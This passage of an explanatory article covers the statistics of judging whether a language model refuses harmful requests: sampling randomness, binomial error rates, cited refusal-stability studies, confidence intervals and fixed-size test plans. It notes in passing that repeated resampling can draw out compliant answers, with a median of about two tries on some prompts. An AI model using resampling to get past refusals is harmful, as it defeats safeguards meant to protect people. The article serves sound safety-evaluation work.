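# How many samples are needed to decide whether a language model will refuse

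## What does it mean to say that a model will refuse?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions or a defamatory article about a real person. A response that declines a request is called a refusal. Before a release, and often after it, developers and outside auditors check this training by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests, called a benchmark, and counting the refusals.

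Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one day and full instructions the next, even if nobody has changed the model. "The model will refuse" is therefore a claim about a probability, and an evaluator can learn very little about that probability from a single response. The evaluator has to send the same prompt many times, pay for every response, and eventually stop and decide. The number of responses needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know and how often they can tolerate a wrong decision.

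### Where the randomness comes from

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token v) = exp(l_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(l_w / τ)

Here l_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called the temperature. In stochastic decoding, the software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Drawing token by token is therefore equivalent to drawing a complete response from the model's distribution over responses, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language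 Models* (2026) stresses that no step involves an approximation.

Suppose a model can open its response to a harmful prompt with only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", and the logit of "Sorry" is higher by 3. At temperature 1, the response opens with "Sure" 4.7% of the time. That falls to 0.25% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 12% at 1.5. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. At temperature 1, a share of 0.9 excludes "Sure", while a share of 0.99 keeps it. A refusal probability therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, and a figure quoted without the settings is incomplete.

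Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and those tokens are random draws too. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) took a request for help with identity theft and fixed only the first sentence of the reasoning in a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. When the reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", 15 fresh completions scored 0.98 on average on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", all 15 scored zero. The researchers had picked prompts on which the reasoning had a large effect, so the case is extreme. Still, it means that a fresh response from such a model has to include a freshly drawn chain of thought.

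Anyone running an open-weight model can set its temperature, but outsiders testing the leading commercial models mostly no longer can. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and any request for token probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error on any non-default temperature or top-p, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash*. DeepSeek still lets users choose the temperature. Its guide *The Temperature Parameter* gives a default of 1.0 and recommends 0.0 for coding and 1.3 for conversation.

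An evaluator has to sample responses to estimate how likely a model is to refuse. Calculating the exact probability would require token probabilities, which an outside evaluator may not have. Even with them, the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every possible response that is not a refusal, and there are far too many.

### From responses to a rate

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which a judge labels each response 0 or 1. A sample is one response with its label. The judge can be a list of phrases, a classifier, another language model or a person. In the paper's refusal experiment, a response counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase of apology, and people read and labelled the other responses.

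Let the label be 1 when the response is not a refusal. The non-refusal rate, p, is the probability that a fresh response to a given prompt, under fixed settings, gets a 1. If the evaluator draws n independent responses, the number X of non-refusals follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

P(X = x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

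On average, X equals np, where p is the probability that a response is not a refusal. If p is 1%, 20 samples will all be refusals with probability 0.99^20, or 82%. If p is 5%, that probability is 0.95^20, or 36%. Twenty refusals in a row are therefore likely at the lower rate and unsurprising at the higher one. These probabilities assume that p stays constant, that the samples are independent and that the judge labels them correctly. The last two assumptions are especially doubtful in real evaluations.

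### What counts as a refusal

A model's measured refusal rate depends on how partial answers are counted. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used a judge to sort responses to 876 harmful prompts into refusals, partial answers (limited information with caveats or warnings) and compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 83.1% of responses were refusals, 10.9% were partial answers and 5.9% were compliance. The average non-refusal rate is therefore about 6% if partial answers count as refusals and about 17% if they don't.

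The choice can matter even more for single prompts. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones in 20 tries, so the observed compliance rate is either 35% or 90%, depending on whether partial answers count as compliance. Those 20 tries span four temperatures, so they mix several values of p. Some evaluators, including Yamaguchi and colleagues, avoid the binary choice by using a graded score. This gives an average degree of compliance, but reporting how often the model fails still requires a cut-off. The evaluator should set it before sampling starts, since a cut-off chosen afterwards can move the result in whichever direction is convenient.

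In commercial systems, a refusal may not come from the model itself. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes separate safety classifiers that can decline a request before any output appears or cut the response off partway. Developers can also have the declined request sent to another Claude model, which may answer it. If it does, someone studying the first model would count a refusal, but a user of the whole system would not. Later requests in the same conversation can then go straight to the second model for about an hour, so an evaluator who repeats prompts with this feature on may be sampling the wrong model without noticing.

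A response that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful, because the model may agree to help and then produce something vague, wrong or incoherent. The harmful-output rate is the probability that a judge of harm rates a fresh response as harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a prompt this way, using a judge that scores responses on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 and counting scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. If a model fails to refuse 5% of the time and one in five of those responses are judged harmful, its harmful-output rate is 1%. The same binomial arithmetic applies to both rates, but harmful responses take more samples to observe because they are rarer than non-refusals.

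### Four questions that look like one

An evaluator who asks whether a model will refuse may mean any of four things, and an answer to one can be nearly useless for the others.

A prompt's refusal rate has to be estimated with a margin of error, and halving that margin takes about four times as many samples.

Often we only need to know whether the refusal rate is above some limit. The number of samples needed then depends on how far the true rate is from that limit. A handful is enough for a prompt that the model answers half the time, while a prompt with a rate close to the limit can take thousands. Longjohn and colleagues estimated how many of 100 harmful prompts had a refusal probability above 95%, and with ten responses per prompt their estimate was somewhat too low. This is understandable, because a prompt with a refusal probability of exactly 95% produces ten refusals in a row 60% of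 the time.

Estimating the average over a benchmark takes far fewer samples per prompt, because the samples are pooled. If the average non-refusal rate is 5%, one response to each of 100 prompts estimates it with a standard error of at most about two percentage points, but provides almost no information about any single prompt. The average also does not show how the failures are spread. It is the same whether the model answers each of the 100 prompts 5% of the time or always answers five and always refuses the other 95, though these would be very different models to release. Longjohn and colleagues therefore consider the number of prompts beyond a limit and the lowest refusal probability in the set, as well as the mean.

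Finally, someone responsible for a deployed model may want to know whether any of the next k responses will fail. If all of them answer the same prompt, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1% and k = 100, this is 63%. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. On average, this produces one harmful output a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 responses below 1%, p has to be about one in 100,000 or less, and a few hundred clean samples cannot establish a rate that low.

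### Why greedy decoding does not help

Evaluators have often avoided this problem by using greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. The result is repeatable and requires only one response per prompt, but users of a randomly sampled model don't get responses generated this way. A token with probability 0.45 should appear in 45% of draws, whereas greedy decoding picks it every time if it is the most likely token and never if another is more likely.

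In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, greedy decoding opens with "Sorry" whether "Sure" has a probability of 0.25%, 4.7% or 12%. The evaluator records a refusal in each case and learns neither the prompt's rate nor whether it is above or below a limit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that if the greedy response is safe, the evaluation reports zero risk, while the true risk of at least one harmful response in k random draws is 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the probability of a harmful response. At q = 5% and k = 20, the true risk is 64%. Greedy decoding can also make the opposite error, when the most likely response complies but most of the others would have been refusals.

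The case against greedy decoding is weaker for benchmark averages, since errors in both directions can cancel. Longjohn and colleagues also compared two OpenAI models on 80 everyday prompts. Under greedy decoding, one model was preferred on 41 of them (51%), close to the sampled average of 51 to 53%. But errors don't always cancel, and they are less likely to for refusals of harmful prompts, because most of them are in the same direction. GPT-4o mini refused 98 of the 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, but with 50 random responses per prompt, the most likely number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94.

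Angell and colleagues report a far larger gap. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy response to 1.6% of 313 harmful prompts, and at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples to 74.0% of them. A prompt can count toward the 74.0% even if the model almost never responds to it harmfully. If the model does so at a rate of one in 10,000, the prompt has a 63% chance of being counted. Judge errors also matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, on average, would count about 63% of prompts even if the model never failed. Still, a single greedy response can't show whether the rate is zero or just small, and that difference matters a great deal over many responses.

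Greedy evaluation does suit a model that its operator also runs greedily, though even at temperature zero Larsen saw some labels change between repeats.

### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator who asks whether a rate is acceptable then either clears the model (or the prompt) or flags it. The limit is the highest rate the evaluator will accept. A false alarm is flagging a model whose rate is within the limit, and its probability is written α. A false clearance is clearing a model whose rate is above the limit, and its probability is written β. Both errors can happen even when the judge labels every response correctly.

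Suppose the evaluator accepts a non-refusal rate of up to 1%. A rate of 1.01% is over the limit, but distinguishing it from 1% with error probabilities of 5% would take roughly ten million samples. So the evaluator also chooses a higher rate that the test must detect, here 5%. The test has to keep α low for rates of 1% or less and β low for rates of 5% or more. It gives no guarantee for rates in between, such as 3%. An evaluator who needs one there has to move the two rates closer together, which requires more samples.

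Estimates also have an error probability, expressed as a confidence level. Over many repetitions, at least 95% of the intervals produced by a method at the 95% level will contain the true rate. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that the model is safe, and a model can pass a test at that level and still fail on the next request.

Twenty samples are too few to distinguish a model with a 1% non-refusal rate from one with a 5% rate. If the evaluator flags a model after any non-refusal, they will wrongly flag the 1% model 18% of the time (α) and miss the 5% model 36% of the time (β). Requiring two non-refusals cuts α to 1.7% but raises β to 74%. No other cut-off makes both errors small.

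## How often does the answer change when the same prompt is asked again?

For most harmful prompts, the answer doesn't change in 20 tries. A minority of prompts get refusals on some tries but not others. The measured size of that minority depends on the model, the temperature, the judge and the number of tries.

If a prompt has a non-refusal rate of p, the chance that n independent responses include both a refusal and a non-refusal is 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, this chance is 19% with four responses and 64% with 20. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different shares of "unstable" prompts only because one collected more responses per prompt.

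### Twenty responses per prompt

In the October 2026 version of the experiment, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompts came from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had no added text to trick the model into complying. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 responses. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed gives a new draw.

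A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Larsen says a prompt "flips" if its 20 labels are not all the same. The share of prompts that flipped was 18.4% for Gemma, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5, 27.3% for Llama and 27.7% for Qwen 3.

Many of these flips are between a refusal and a partial answer. The average over the four models is 24.9% with three labels. It falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Some of the remaining flips come from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical text.

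Flips become more common as the temperature rises. Across five responses at the same temperature, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Llama's rate rose most, from 5.1% to 23.6%. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of responses, so more flips do not necessarily mean fewer refusals. Larsen suspects that some responses at higher temperatures were too incoherent to count as help.

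Responses can change even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) because of rounding. A server processes many requests together, and the mix affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the last digits of the result. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then differs too. Llama produced the same text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for 17.6%. The decision to refuse changes much less often than the wording. In the greedy runs of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 12–58% of responses repeated exactly, but the refusal verdict changed in only 1.0–4.3% of cases, and changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the averages.

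The instability is also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 requests for copyrighted material. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of them, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Larsen attributes this to the models having learned a clear rule about self-harm but not about reproducing a song or a book. That seems plausible, and it means that a flip rate depends partly on which topics are in the benchmark. Adding more requests for song lyrics would probably raise it, and there is no reason to expect a quarter of prompts about weapons instructions to flip.

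Larsen also estimates how many tries a user would need to get a compliant response. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 responses complied, and among these the median expected number of tries was two. This estimate leaves out every prompt that got no compliant response in 20 tries, including most of those with a compliance rate of 1%. The lowest rate it can record is 5%, which is one compliant response in 20. The estimate therefore shows that some prompts need very few tries, but it gives no information about those that would take a few hundred.

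### Are three samples enough?

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, based on a resampling exercise with Llama 3.1 8B. From the 20 responses to each prompt, Larsen drew a smaller number at random, took their most common label, and checked whether it matched the most common label among all 20. This part of the study used a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and 32% of prompts flipped. The last column below divides the mismatches by that 32%.

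| Samples per prompt | Agreement with the 20-sample majority | Mismatches among prompts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 23% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 15% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 12% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 7% |

The overall agreement is high mainly because 68% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times, so any single sample would match. On the prompts whose labels varied, the majority label from three samples was still wrong about one time in seven.

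Even these figures probably overstate the agreement, because the reference is itself only 20 samples. Larsen sampled without replacement, so ten samples make up half of the reference they are checked against, and 20 samples always agree with it. A new set of 20 might have a different majority. If a prompt has a non-refusal rate of 40%, 20 new responses will contain more non-refusals than refusals 13% of the time, and equal numbers another 12% of the time.

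The 20 draws also mix four temperatures, but a deployed model normally runs at one, so Larsen repeated the comparison at each temperature, with five responses as the reference. Three samples agreed with the majority 99.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 94.8% at temperature 1.0. In the latest version of the paper, Larsen suggests one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at high ones, and ten when pooling across temperatures.

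Even with these refinements, an evaluator might still object that the majority label from three samples is a reasonable guide to what a model usually does but doesn't show how often it does something else. In the running example, the majority of three responses will be refusals 99.97% of the time at a non-refusal rate of 1%, and 99.3% of the time at 5%. Three samples are therefore almost perfect by Larsen's measure on both prompts, yet they provide almost no help in telling an acceptable prompt from an unacceptable one. Looking for any non-refusal is not much better, since all three responses will be refusals 86% of the time at the 5% rate.

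### A hundred responses instead of three

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows a method from electronics, where engineers run components under stress to make faults show up sooner. Broadwater sends the same prompts many times at several temperatures and counts the failures. The main experiment used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, to imitate an ordinary benchmark. The deeper test collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

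With three samples, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.978 on a safety scale with a maximum of 1. With 100 samples, GPT-OSS had a failure rate of 7.8% and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples hides large differences between models.

The difference between the models may be real, but it probably didn't show up because of the larger number of samples. An average failure rate has the same expected value with three samples per prompt as with 100, and the extra samples only make it less noisy. The scoring scale, which gives half marks to a response that fails to refuse but isn't harmful, doesn't fully explain the gap either. On that scale, the labels from the 100-sample test would give GPT-OSS about 0.92 and Gemma about 0.88. Chance is a poor explanation for a drop of that size across 90 prompts, so something else probably differed between the two measurements.

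Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a shorter paper on the same method, reports an average failure rate of 14.4% with three samples, and no failures for 81.7% of prompt-model combinations. It argues that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk because estimates start near zero and rise with more samples. The fuller paper is more careful, and notes that the averages are already above zero with one sample.

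The share of prompts with at least one failure does rise with more samples. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. For every model tested, the share of scenarios with at least one unsafe run grew as runs were added. This share can never fall with more runs, but the size of the increase shows how many scenarios fail only occasionally.

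Broadwater's most useful result is that the ratio between two models' failure rates depends heavily on how failure is defined. If only harmful responses count, Gemma fails 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Adding responses that do not clearly refuse raises the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of about 11. Adding gibberish, which made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses and none of Gemma's, lowers the ratio to 2.5. All three ratios come from the same 9,000 responses per model, and more sampling would not show which one is right.

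Broadwater also reports that failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That is believable for an average over 90 prompts, since 20 samples of each make 1,800 responses, but it is misleading for a single prompt. A running average flattens out even when it is far from the true rate, because each new response moves it less. The 51st can move it by at most two percentage points. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points after 20 samples and 3.1 after 50. An evaluator who stops at 50 samples will see no failures 8% of the time if the true rate is 5%, and 61% of the time if it is 1%.

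### Counting the prompts below a limit

Longjohn and colleagues' study of GPT-4o mini is closer to the evaluator's problem because it estimates how many of 100 harmful prompts have a refusal rate above 95%. They sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

For each prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that its true refusal rate is above 95%. They did not simply count the prompts with an observed rate above 95%, because that would treat ten refusals out of ten as proof. Their method is Bayesian, so it needs a starting assumption, called a prior. They chose Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, because they expected the model to refuse most prompts either nearly always or nearly never. After r refusals in n responses, the distribution becomes Beta(0.5 + r, 0.5 + n − r).

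Under this rule, ten refusals out of ten give a 69% probability that the true refusal rate is above 95%. Fifty out of fifty give 98%, and 49 out of 50 give 84%. Adding these probabilities over all the prompts gives the expected number of prompts with a true refusal rate above 95%, and the same probabilities determine how likely each possible number is. Ten responses per prompt produced too low a count because even a prompt that was refused all ten times added only 0.69 to the total.

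With 50 responses per prompt, the most likely count is 94 out of 100, which leaves about six weak prompts. Greedy decoding had exposed only two. The difference matters to someone who has to find and fix the weak prompts. For at least one of the 100 prompts, the model almost never refused.

The estimate depends on the prior, though less with 50 responses than with ten. It describes the set of prompts as a whole better than it describes any single prompt. The method took 5,000 responses, and choosing adaptively which prompt to ask next gave no clear advantage on this benchmark.

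### What carries over to the models of 2026

Larsen tested only models with up to 12 billion parameters and warns that larger ones may behave differently. Existing data on frontier models, the most capable available, usually include only a few responses per prompt.

The widest comparison is in Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six models at their default settings. For each model, Jordan then took the prompts it had refused, left out the openly harmful ones, and sent the rest four more times. Among prompts with clear labels, Claude Opus 5 gave mixed answers to 10.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15.0% and GPT-5.6 sol to 1.9%. These figures depend heavily on the rule for handling disagreements between the two judges. Other defensible rules put GPT-5.6 sol between 1.1% and 29.1%, and Jordan advises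 against using the figures to rank models.

Four draws are also an unreliable basis for calling a prompt borderline. The prompts that Jordan classed as mixed got compliant responses 42.3% of the time in the draws used to select them, but only 23.1% when asked again. This is regression to the mean, because requiring at least one compliant response favours prompts that happened to get more of them than usual.

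*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 dangerous biology prompts that models should refuse, with ten responses per prompt from each model. It counted a prompt as refused if the model declined at least seven times out of ten. Ten prompts were refused by every model under that standard, and four when all ten responses had to be refusals. The looser standard is very lenient for safety purposes, since a model that fails to refuse a prompt 30% of the time would still meet it in 65% of ten-response tests. Even the strict standard would pass a model with a 5% non-refusal rate more often than not.

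Some frontier models look very consistent. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a set of 12 borderline biology requests five times each, and the model refused all 60 times. But the 95% confidence interval for that refusal rate runs from 94% to 100%, so the result is still compatible with an average non-refusal rate of 5%.

Others sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly asked models to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. At temperature 0, GPT-5.1 Chat refused 6 times out of 20 in one round and 3 out of 20 in a later one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time, so the drop isn't good evidence that the model's safeguards weakened. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times through the web interface and never through the developer interface,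 a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

With commercial models, the variation can also come from the software around the model. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that when coding agents were run on identical tasks, the provider's safety system stopped some attempts and let others through. Technical faults can also look like refusals. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused at random 42% of the time. These "refusals" were actually errors from an overloaded server, and the published version withdraws the figure.

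Frontier models, like small models, can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Larsen's percentages can't be assumed to hold for them, though. The frontier studies used different prompts, judges and numbers of responses, so they don't show whether a 2026 model flips more or less often than Llama 3.1 8B.

Developers can also change commercial models at any time. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first round, with the same prompts and grading. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate stayed at 95%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's fell by 12. Each rate rests on 3,980 responses, so its standard error from random sampling is below one point, and the three shifts reflect real changes in the systems. Almost all of Gemini's refusals, for instance, now came from a filter in Google's service. Taking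 ten times as many samples in May would have made the estimates for these three models more precise, but they would still have been out of date by July.

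## How many samples does a test of fixed size need?

The simplest plan is to choose the number of samples in advance, collect them all and then decide. If the evaluator only wants to rule out a non-refusal rate above 5%, 59 samples can be enough. Avoiding false alarms as well takes about three times as many.

### When every response is a refusal

At a non-refusal rate of p, n independent responses are all refusals with probability (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has seen n refusals and nothing else can look for the rate at which that result would have had only a 5% chance:

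(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on p. If p were any higher, the sample would have included at least one non-refusal more than 95% of the time. After 20 refusals in a row the bound is 13.9%, so a model that answers the prompt one time in eight could still have produced them.

For runs of more than about 30 samples, the bound is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, a high bound on the refusal rate after a few samples reflects how little the evaluator knows, and the true rate may be far lower.

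Solving for n instead gives the number of unbroken refusals that it takes to show that p is below a chosen value:

| To show that p is below | Refusals in a row, 95% confidence | Refusals in a row, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many samples, which makes plain sampling impractical for very rare outputs. Three samples, the minimum that Larsen recommends, are too few to show that the model refuses more often than it complies, because three refusals in a row are still compatible with a non-refusal rate of 63%.

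The bound holds only if the evaluator fixes n beforehand and counts every response. Someone who draws 300 samples from a model that fails to refuse 5% of the time has a 52% chance of finding 59 consecutive refusals somewhere among them, so finding such a run does not establish that the rate is below 5%.

### When some responses are not refusals

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any count. Suppose x of n responses are non-refusals. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer non-refusals would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, and it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate and n are.

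With no non-refusals, the upper end of the two-sided interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than the 3/n above because the interval allows a 2.5% error at each end. The difference can change the conclusion. For the 60 refusals out of 60 that *RefusalBench* recorded for Claude Opus 4.7, the two-sided interval includes average non-refusal rates up to 6.0%, while the one-sided bound is 4.9%. An evaluator concerned only about rates being too high can reasonably use the one-sided bound, but should choose it before seeing the data.

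Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to the harmful-output rate of a single prompt. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, so the lower end of the interval stayed at zero however many samples they drew. At temperature 1.0 they saw four harmful responses, and the interval jumped upwards after each one. The jumps are large when n is small. For example, after 59 refusals the one-sided upper bound is just under 5%, and a non-refusal on the 60th try raises it to 7.7%.

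Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, often called the Wald interval. With p̂ = x/n as the observed rate, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This fails badly near 0 and 1, where refusal rates usually are. If all n responses are refusals, p̂ is zero and so is the width of the interval, which implies the rate is known perfectly. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, has the same problem, because resampling 20 refusals can only give 20 refusals.

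Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known success rates. With 100 samples, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. But they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few were near 0 or 1, where coverage is worse. At a true non-refusal rate of 1%, all 100 samples are refusals 37% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate, so its coverage is about 63%. With 24 samples, coverage falls to 21%, according to McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*.

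Coverage also does not improve steadily with more samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that coverage at a true rate of 0.5% is 94.5% with 591 samples and 79.2% with 592. The extra sample makes the interval for a single failure slightly narrower, so its upper end falls just below 0.5% and the interval misses the true rate. Exactly one failure is a common result at that rate, so coverage drops by 15 percentage points.

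Two alternatives avoid the collapse. The Wilson interval contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). It calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so the width doesn't shrink to zero when p̂ does. The Bayesian interval takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution, which is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) if the evaluator starts by treating all rates as equally likely (a uniform prior). For 20 samples, the four methods give:

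| Method | No non-refusals | One non-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or beta interval because they consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. McGrath and Burke estimate that Clopper–Pearson requires about 40% more samples than Wilson. To estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.4 percentage points, they calculate 2,500 samples for Wilson and 3,300 for Clopper–Pearson. Their figures for Clopper–Pearson look too high. With 27 non-refusals in 2,700 samples, its interval runs from about 0.66% to 1.45%, which is already 0.4 points on either side of its centre. The figure of 3,300 seems to come from requiring the upper end alone to lie within 0.4 points of the observed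 rate.

Clopper–Pearson is still the safer choice for clearing a model. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage can't fall below the stated level. The Wilson interval has no such guarantee. Brown and colleagues recommend it for small samples, but they found that its coverage drops sharply when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. With 20 samples and a true non-refusal rate of 0.85%, for example, it contains the true rate only 84% of the time, because a single non-refusal pushes its lower end above 0.85% and makes the model look worse than it is.

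The number of samples needed for a Bayesian interval can depend heavily on the prior. To reach a 95% probability that p is below 5%, an evaluator with a uniform prior needs 58 refusals in a row, almost the same as with the exact bound. Under the prior that Longjohn and colleagues used, which favours rates near 0 and 1, 38 are enough. But a prompt with a true rate of 5% produces 38 straight refusals 14% of the time. The 95% probability is right on average over a set of prompts whose rates resemble the prior, and the smaller sample is justified if most prompts are in fact refused nearly always. It doesn't limit how often a prompt at the 5% limit is falsely cleared, so an evaluator who has to defend a decision about one such prompt shouldn't rely on it for that.

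### Separating 1% from 5%

A run of 59 refusals limits false clearances, but as a test it is very hard on good models. A model with an acceptable non-refusal rate of 1% produces 59 refusals in a row only 55% of the time, so the evaluator would wrongly flag it 45% of the time. Drawing more samples and still demanding a perfect record would make this worse. The evaluator has to allow a few non-refusals and draw enough extra samples to keep false clearances below 5%:

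| Non-refusals allowed | Samples | False clearance at 5% | False alarm at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 4.8% | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 5.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 5.0% | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 181 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The last row shows the smallest test of fixed size that keeps both error rates at or below 5%. The evaluator draws 181 samples, clears the model if four or fewer are non-refusals, and otherwise flags it. With four non-refusals in 181 samples, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is just under 5%, so the interval and the test agree.

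Factories have used tests of this kind for decades to accept or reject batches of parts. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency, sets out the general method. If c is the number of failures allowed, p₀ the acceptable rate and p₁ the unacceptable one, n and c have to satisfy

P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α when p = p₀

P(X ≤ c) ≤ β when p = p₁

where X follows the binomial distribution. There is no simple formula for the solution, but a computer finds it at once by trying c = 0, 1, 2 and so on, as in the table. Because X is a whole number, the errors rarely come out at exactly 5%.

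A test's operating characteristic curve plots the probability of clearance against the true rate. For the 181-sample test, it falls from 96% at a rate of 1% to 70% at 2%, 37% at 3%, 15% at 4% and 4.9% at 5%. The test therefore clears a model with a 3% rate about one time in three, and people who read only "cleared" may assume that the model's rate is close to 1%.

The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary error levels in industry as 5% for false alarms and 10% for false clearances. Its example for telling a 1% failure rate from a 5% one uses 134 samples and allows three failures. The chapter calculates a false clearance probability of just under 8% for a batch of 1,000 parts. For a model, the probability is 9.3%, because the responses don't come from a finite batch. The customary levels suit a buyer who can return a faulty part, but for harmful requests, false clearance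 is usually the worse mistake. Cutting its probability from 9.3% to 4.9% takes only 47 more samples. Getting both errors down to 1% takes 344 samples, with eight non-refusals allowed.

### What happens as the two rates move closer

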